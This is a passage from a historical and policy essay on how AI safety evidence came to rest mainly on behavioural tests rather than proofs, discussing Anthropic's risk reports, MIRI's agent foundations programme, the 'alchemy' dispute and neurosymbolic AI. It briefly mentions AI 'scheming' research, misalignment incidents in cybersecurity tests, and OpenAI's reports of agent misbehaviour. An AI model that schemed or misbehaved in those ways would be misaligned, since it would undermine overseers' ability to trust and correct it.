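Written reasoning is hard to classify as evidence. It reveals more than a final answer, but it is still text the model produces and can leave things out, so it is closer to behavioural evidence than to a study of activations.

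### Whether to accept this evidence

The first argument for accepting behavioural evidence is that there is no substitute for it. A law that required a proof about a model of this size would amount to a ban. A ban would do harm, because the same abilities that make these models dangerous also help people defend computer networks. For that reason, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 first to defenders and infrastructure providers. Aviation regulators have also approved software for decades without a measured failure rate. A staged release also produces evidence that no laboratory test can, since a company that starts with a small group of users can find faults while the harm is still limited.

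The comparison with aviation is limited, though, because AI developers can't offer the disciplined development that aircraft regulators accept in place of a numerical measure of safety. Training sets the weights, and nobody can trace them to requirements. An aircraft maker also has to satisfy an outside authority before its aircraft can carry passengers. The authority can refuse approval, and the maker can't change the standard to suit the aircraft.

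Much of the case for demanding more from developers comes from their own documents. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, which had completed one of the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges by April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". It released a more capable model in June. By September, in the system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Outside testers at METR found results consistent with the card's assessment, so the company wasn't relying only on its own opinion. But its stated confidence that the risk was low fell as its models improved,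 and a regulator would want evidence that its rigour had increased as fast as their capabilities.

How much evidence to demand should depend on what happens if the evidence is wrong. A bank can apologise for a rude chatbot and correct it the next day, so passing tests and closely monitoring complaints are enough. An attack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen can't be undone, and developers can't rely on learning from early users if the first failure is catastrophic. For harms like these, a developer that can't bound the risk should restrict what the model can access or who can use it, or delay its release.

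Regulators could also ask for three things that need no new science. A developer could list the defeaters of its argument and let an outside tester look for them. It could prove correct the small programs that confine a model, as the bank did with its access control. Before it tests its next model, Anthropic could state the feasibility score at which it would conclude that the model had crossed the second biology threshold.

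## How far the old rivalry explains today's standards

Laboratories and regulators now rely mainly on behavioural tests, much as DARPA did in 1987. But they might have done so even if Rosenblatt and Minsky had never quarrelled, because these tests work on any system. To show that the rivalry shaped today's standards, a historian would have to find people, money or publications that carried its lessons into AI safety research. A few such links exist, but simpler explanations fit most of the historical record at least as well.

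### Events, papers and grants

In July 2026 a researcher published a genealogy of AI safety, which catalogues 323 events and 129 actors (mostly organisations) from 2005 onwards. The events include papers, grants and the founding of institutes. One category, foundations and strategy, covers philosophical work on humanity's future, forecasting and the mathematics of idealised agents. It falls from 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical safety, which includes testing and interpretability, rises to about 60 per cent.

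In this catalogue, foundational work continued while other work grew, so its fall from 67 to 6 per cent of events does not show that experiment displaced theory. The earliest period has six foundational events out of nine, spread over nine years, and the latest has about five out of roughly 90, within two and a half years. Even this pattern may be an artefact, because the compiler collected the events alone and searched the recent years in far more detail. The compiler warns that the counts measure what the catalogue recorded, which may differ from what happened.

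The compiler also counted papers by searching titles and abstracts for set phrases. Papers on interpretability rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. A separate search counted every AI safety paper once:

| Year | Interpretability papers | All AI safety papers | Interpretability papers per 100 safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20 |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19 |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14 |
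| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12 |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17 |

The two searches used different phrases, so the last column is a rough comparison, not a true share. Interpretability research grew about tenfold in four years, but the whole field did too, which means researchers did not shift from testing towards inspection or the reverse.

Of the $764 million in grants that the catalogue itemises, about $1 million went to interpretability and $97 million to evaluations, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Two-thirds of the evaluation money is budgets for government bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union. These figures exclude what companies spend on their own staff, who do much of the interpretability research, and the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. The catalogue also lists ARIA's programme on formal guarantees at $74 million. Governments were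 willing to fund proofs as well as tests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field had inherited a settled preference for test scores.

### MIRI and the mathematics of agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest case of a mathematical programme that lost ground to experiments on trained models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would mean better morals. Yudkowsky then decided they were wrong. According to MIRI, it turned to aligning smarter-than-human AI around 2003 and made "agent foundations" its main research in 2013.

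Agent foundations is the attempt to describe an ideal reasoner mathematically before anyone builds one. Much of it concerns logical uncertainty. Nobody has calculated the digit of pi at position 10¹⁰⁰, and a sensible person would give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of pi, so one possibility must have probability 1 and the others 0. An AI system that reasons about calculations it has no time to finish needs a better rule. Another part of the programme concerns how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

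In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety research, evaluated MIRI's research. MIRI submitted five recent results it considered particularly noteworthy, and Open Philanthropy sent those that had been written up to four technical advisers and eight outside academics. One of its officers also spent about 100 hours studying the programme. Most reviewers found the results "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and the advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The exception was a paper about the proof assistant HOL. Its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. MIRI had predicted that reviewers with so little time would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress.

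The advisers also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to powerful AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. A year later it raised its support to $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) attributes the change largely to one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, by a researcher whom the machine learning community regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of most of the advisers' opinions.

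This episode is the best evidence of a link between the camps and funding because of who the four advisers were. They included Chris Olah, who later introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability", and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, both of whom worked on neural networks. People from the connectionist side therefore helped decide how much funding a programme of logic and proof would receive, and it received more when a respected member of their own field vouched for it. But the advisers' main doubt depended on a forecast about which technology would arrive first, and the forecast was good. They also did not object to proof itself, since the paper that impressed a reviewer most was about a proof assistant. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

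MIRI's later decisions fit badly with a simple story of experiment beating theory. From 2017 to 2020 it put most of its effort into new, engineering-heavy research, which it then declared had "largely failed". By January 2024 it had made policy and public communication its priorities. That June, MIRI (2024) announced that it would part with its agent foundations team, which worked on theory. Its leaders had given up on both kinds of research because they had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

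Some of those involved still defend the mathematics. An employee, giving a personal opinion in a discussion of MIRI (2025) and its fundraising, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. One of the theorists asked for new funding in *Leaving MIRI, seeking funding*. The programme lost its institutional home while some people still believed in it, as Rosenblatt's perceptrons did after 1966. The analogy is limited, because Rosenblatt lacked a training method, while MIRI believed it had too little time.

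### A community with its own rules

Studies of how AI safety researchers work should show traces of the old camps if the researchers learned their standards of evidence there. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community produces and spreads knowledge, and trace its ideas to a different source. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), in the distant future and in threats to human survival merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examine four places where the community does this work: web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

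Ahmed and colleagues describe how a small community's habits could reach official rules. A student might meet the community's ideas in a reading group, choose a job to act on them and then judge new work on a forum with others who have done the same. Members keep their standards when they move into companies, universities and government. In this account, the standards spread through moral concern about catastrophe rather than through the rivalry between symbolic and connectionist AI.

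AI safety is unusual in having few academic referees. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,550 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. All 1,770 ethics papers came from two established conferences. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added to an existing collection by searching the output of 35 laboratories and other groups, along with individual researchers.

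Critics think this distance from universities has weakened the evidence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers gave the AI professor David Krueger three reasons for not publishing in the usual places: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The article also describes a paper that compares research on "scheming" by AI models with the 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers hoping for a result read too much into what the animals did. The paper argues that scheming is serious enough to require stricter evidence.

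Their complaint would apply to any small group of like-minded experts. DARPA's managers had the same problem with the symbolic laboratories of the 1970s. But ordinary peer review is a doubtful remedy, since conferences take at least three months to publish a paper and some reviewers now use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Transformer, whose main funder is the former Open Philanthropy, also says the forums offer quick, detailed discussion that the usual venues rarely do.

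### The "alchemy" dispute

Some of the fiercest arguments about evidence have been among machine learning researchers themselves. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an older paper of lasting influence. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) explains that he meant the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that nobody understood.

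One of his examples was a network that stopped training after someone changed how the software rounded numbers. The cause turned out to be mundane. A popular training procedure called Adam keeps a running average that retains a share β of its old value at each step, usually 0.999, and after t steps it divides by

1 − βᵗ.

The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, so the program divided by zero. Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, conceded that this was a software bug. They stood by two other cases, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led to a very different training result. Such cases are more worrying for safety assessors, who may learn little about one trained network by testing another, even when the same program produced both from the same data.

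Yann LeCun, who by then led AI research at Facebook, called the speech insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that useful inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous because it had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with guarantees.

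LeCun is right that steam engines worked before anyone understood heat, but their boilers also exploded, so his history is less reassuring about safety. Windows on Theory makes another comparison, with cryptography before its modern mathematical theory. That comparison is closer to the problem of AI misuse, because a cipher, like a chatbot's safeguards, has to withstand people looking for a case in which it fails.

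The two sides were closer than the word "alchemy" suggests. Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigour they meant better experiments more than theorems. They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments, as physicists do, instead of trying things until a score went up, and they called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed in 2018 that researchers delete parts of a new program one at a time to see whether it still works. Activation patching follows the same logic, and both methods can mislead when two parts do the same job.

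Neither Rahimi nor LeCun fits the old symbolic and connectionist camps. Rahimi, who criticized modern neural networks, had won the prize with Recht for a method that passes data through randomly chosen functions and trains only the last layer of weights. LeCun mocked such methods as "1957-style", after the year Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron. The method Rahimi was defending does resemble the perceptron, an early neural network whose association units were randomly wired.

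The quarrel had at least one traceable effect on interpretability. David Bau, then a doctoral student, took Rahimi's side for his own reasons. Bau (2017) reports in *In Code We Trust?* that his friends in medicine considered a rigorous trial enough proof for a treatment. He replied that even 1,000 bits of input allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far more than anyone could test, and that the world keeps changing, partly because people attack any new system. He wanted code to follow rules that a person can understand, and he chose this as his dissertation topic.

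Bau's point about the number of combinations is weaker than it looks. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 random trials without a failure give the same bound on the failure rate whether there are a million possible inputs or 2¹⁰⁰⁰. His point about change is stronger, because the bound no longer holds once the inputs stop resembling those tested. A dispute about evidence clearly led Bau to study how networks work, but it was a dispute within machine learning, 30 years after the heyday of expert systems.

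Yoshua Bengio is an even harder case for the view that researchers keep to their camp's idea of evidence. He helped create deep learning, yet in 2024 he put his name to the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, which suggests that training in neural networks does not necessarily make people distrust proof. He has said he worries that powerful systems could cause catastrophic harm, and the size of that harm seems to have influenced him more than the habits of his field.

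### The argument over hybrid systems

The argument about symbols themselves continues. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since his first book, in 2001, that AI needs both learning from examples and algebra-like rules, in which a variable can stand for anything. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) describes the strengths of the two approaches as complementary, since networks learn well but generalise badly and symbolic systems do the reverse. Neurosymbolic AI combines the two approaches.

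Marcus thinks companies have proved him right without admitting it. Today's coding agents run inside a "harness", ordinary software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus calls Anthropic's Claude Code "plainly neurosymbolic", though he considers its symbolic part a mess. By May 2026, Marcus (2026) was calling the spread of such tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years.

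Two prominent researchers object to combining symbolic methods with neural networks. Scientific American quotes LeCun as saying that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with the way networks learn. A likely reason is that a rule either applies or doesn't, so, like Rosenblatt's hard threshold, it gives backpropagation no slope to follow. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on learning by trial and error, believes that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat those built on human knowledge, a principle he calls the bitter lesson. He told *Nature* that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element "is probably a mistake".

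Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a hybrid. When a model writes a short program and runs it, the calculation is symbolic, but nobody has written rules about the subject for the model the way doctors did for MYCIN. Sutton objects to hand-made knowledge, and a general-purpose programming language contains very little of it. LeCun objects to training a network through a set of rules, which a harness avoids because the network only has to write the commands. Marcus can fairly claim that symbolic tools make networks more useful, but that doesn't mean experts should go back to writing down what they know.

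Marcus's case for hybrid systems is evidence about today's standards, because the best-known champion of symbolic AI appeals mainly to performance, the standard that helped neural networks win. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he argues that hybrids are a stronger starting point because they might generalise better and perform more efficiently. He doesn't offer a proof or claim that people can read the resulting system.

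A reader of that article suggested that neurosymbolic AI might also be a better way to align systems with human values. The strength of that case depends on which part of the system is symbolic. The bank's access control is symbolic, so a proof about it can establish limits on what the chatbot can reveal. In a coding agent, the network decides which programs to write and run, so the symbolic part lets the network do more without making its decisions easier to check.

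### Four other explanations

If feasibility explains today's standards, people should use proof wherever it works, whatever their background, and adopt it soon after it becomes practical. That is largely what has happened. Anthropic, a company built on neural networks, had proofs about 123 software libraries within months of its models becoming able to write them, and it offers no proof about the models themselves because nobody can produce one. MIRI's leaders stopped the agent foundations work when they no longer expected it to succeed in time. But what is feasible depends partly on what earlier funders paid for. Layered networks looked impossible to train for twenty years, and for part of that time hardly anyone in American AI was trying. Inspection might be further along today if more researchers had worked on it in the 1990s, though there is no way to test this.

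Cost is hard to separate from feasibility, since a proof that takes 20 person-years is both difficult and expensive. If cost explained which kind of evidence people use, practice would follow prices. It has in software, where proofs spread when language models made them cheap, and aircraft makers replace tests with proofs where this saves money. But low cost can't be the only reason people use behavioural tests, because the important ones are no longer cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months on a single simulated network, and governments have budgeted tens of millions of dollars for evaluations to get answers about whole systems that they can't get any other way.

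Commercial interest probably leads companies to favour evidence that they can produce quickly and whose publication they control. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research before publication, mostly for how it would look. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would become were held to a much lower standard than claims about its harms. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and related grantmakers.

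The growth of reinforcement learning from human feedback is a further sign of commercial influence. In this method, people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. It began as safety research and turned out to make products better. By the July 2026 genealogy's count, papers on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, about 70-fold, while interpretability papers grew tenfold. The method is a way to train models, not a kind of evidence, but its growth suggests that safety research spreads fastest when it also helps sell products.

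Commercial interest doesn't fully explain today's standards either. Companies have published results that embarrassed them, such as OpenAI's reports of its own agents' misbehaviour. Frankness can be good for a company's reputation, but if commercial interest explains both secrecy and candour, it doesn't predict which a company will choose. Testers with no product to sell provide a better check. The AI Security Institute, a government body with good reason to find fault, also relies mainly on behavioural tests. Companies may influence which results the public sees, but their interests can't be the only reason why safety evidence comes mainly from such tests.

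If law shaped today's standards, and lawmakers reuse what they already know, AI rules should resemble the rules for banks, aircraft and oil platforms, and the paperwork should matter as much as the science. The American state laws fit this well, since they require published frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, annual audits. Safety cases also came to AI from other industries, ones that had had fatal accidents. None of these came from the dispute between symbolists and connectionists. But laboratories were testing models for dangerous abilities before the European code or the state laws existed, which suggests that law did not determine the type of evidence. Lawmakers mostly told companies how to report and justify what they were already doing.

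If the old rivalry explains today's standards, people trained in neural networks should distrust proofs, people from the symbolic side should distrust scores, and both should cite the old disputes when they argue about the standards. Bengio is a counterexample to the first prediction, as are Anthropic's proofs, and Marcus's appeal to performance counts against the second. The third has some support from LeCun, who in 2017 defended methods without guarantees by recalling what the demand for guarantees had once done to his field.

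### Direct links and analogies

LeCun's reply, Bau's choice of dissertation and the advisers who reviewed MIRI are documented links between disputes over evidence and later research. None of them shows anyone writing a safety standard. Olazaran's interviews and Koch and Peterson's archives document how institutions and funders settled the earlier disputes, but they don't cover the people who drafted the European code or the companies' safety frameworks. A historian would need those people's drafts, minutes or memories to connect the earlier disputes to today's standards.

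In the meantime, people often rely on analogy. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, claims that early success, philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulty return about every 30 years, with rounds of criticism starting in 1958, 1988 and 2018. Three rounds are weak evidence of a cycle, and the dates fit loosely. The main criticism assigned to 1958, Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 1965. The third round should by now have brought difficulties or stagnation, but AI has advanced faster since 2018 than in any earlier period.

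Dreyfus used "alchemy" in his title mainly against symbolic programs, and Rahimi used the word against deep learning half a century later. The shared word does not mean that the old quarrel had resumed, because Dreyfus doubted that the programs could ever match human thought, whereas Rahimi accepted that the networks worked and wanted to know why.

Much of the other evidence comes from participants' memories, which also need care. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog surveyed more than 40 works on the history of machine learning and found that many are personal accounts by practitioners, who tend to focus on their own part in events. LeCun's story of the lost decade is one of these. The broad facts support him, but he was the injured party, and he told the story to win an argument.

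The rivalry may have affected today's AI systems more than the rules for assessing them. Once funders and reviewers accepted scores without explanations, researchers were free to build networks that nobody could interpret, and these became the chatbots for which regulators can't get a proof of safety. The rivalry was not the only cause, since these systems also depended on graphics processors and the internet's supply of text. This explanation also holds only if researchers had a usable alternative that was easier to interpret. The rule-based speech recognisers of 1987 were easier to follow than their rivals, but they made too many mistakes to be worth certifying.
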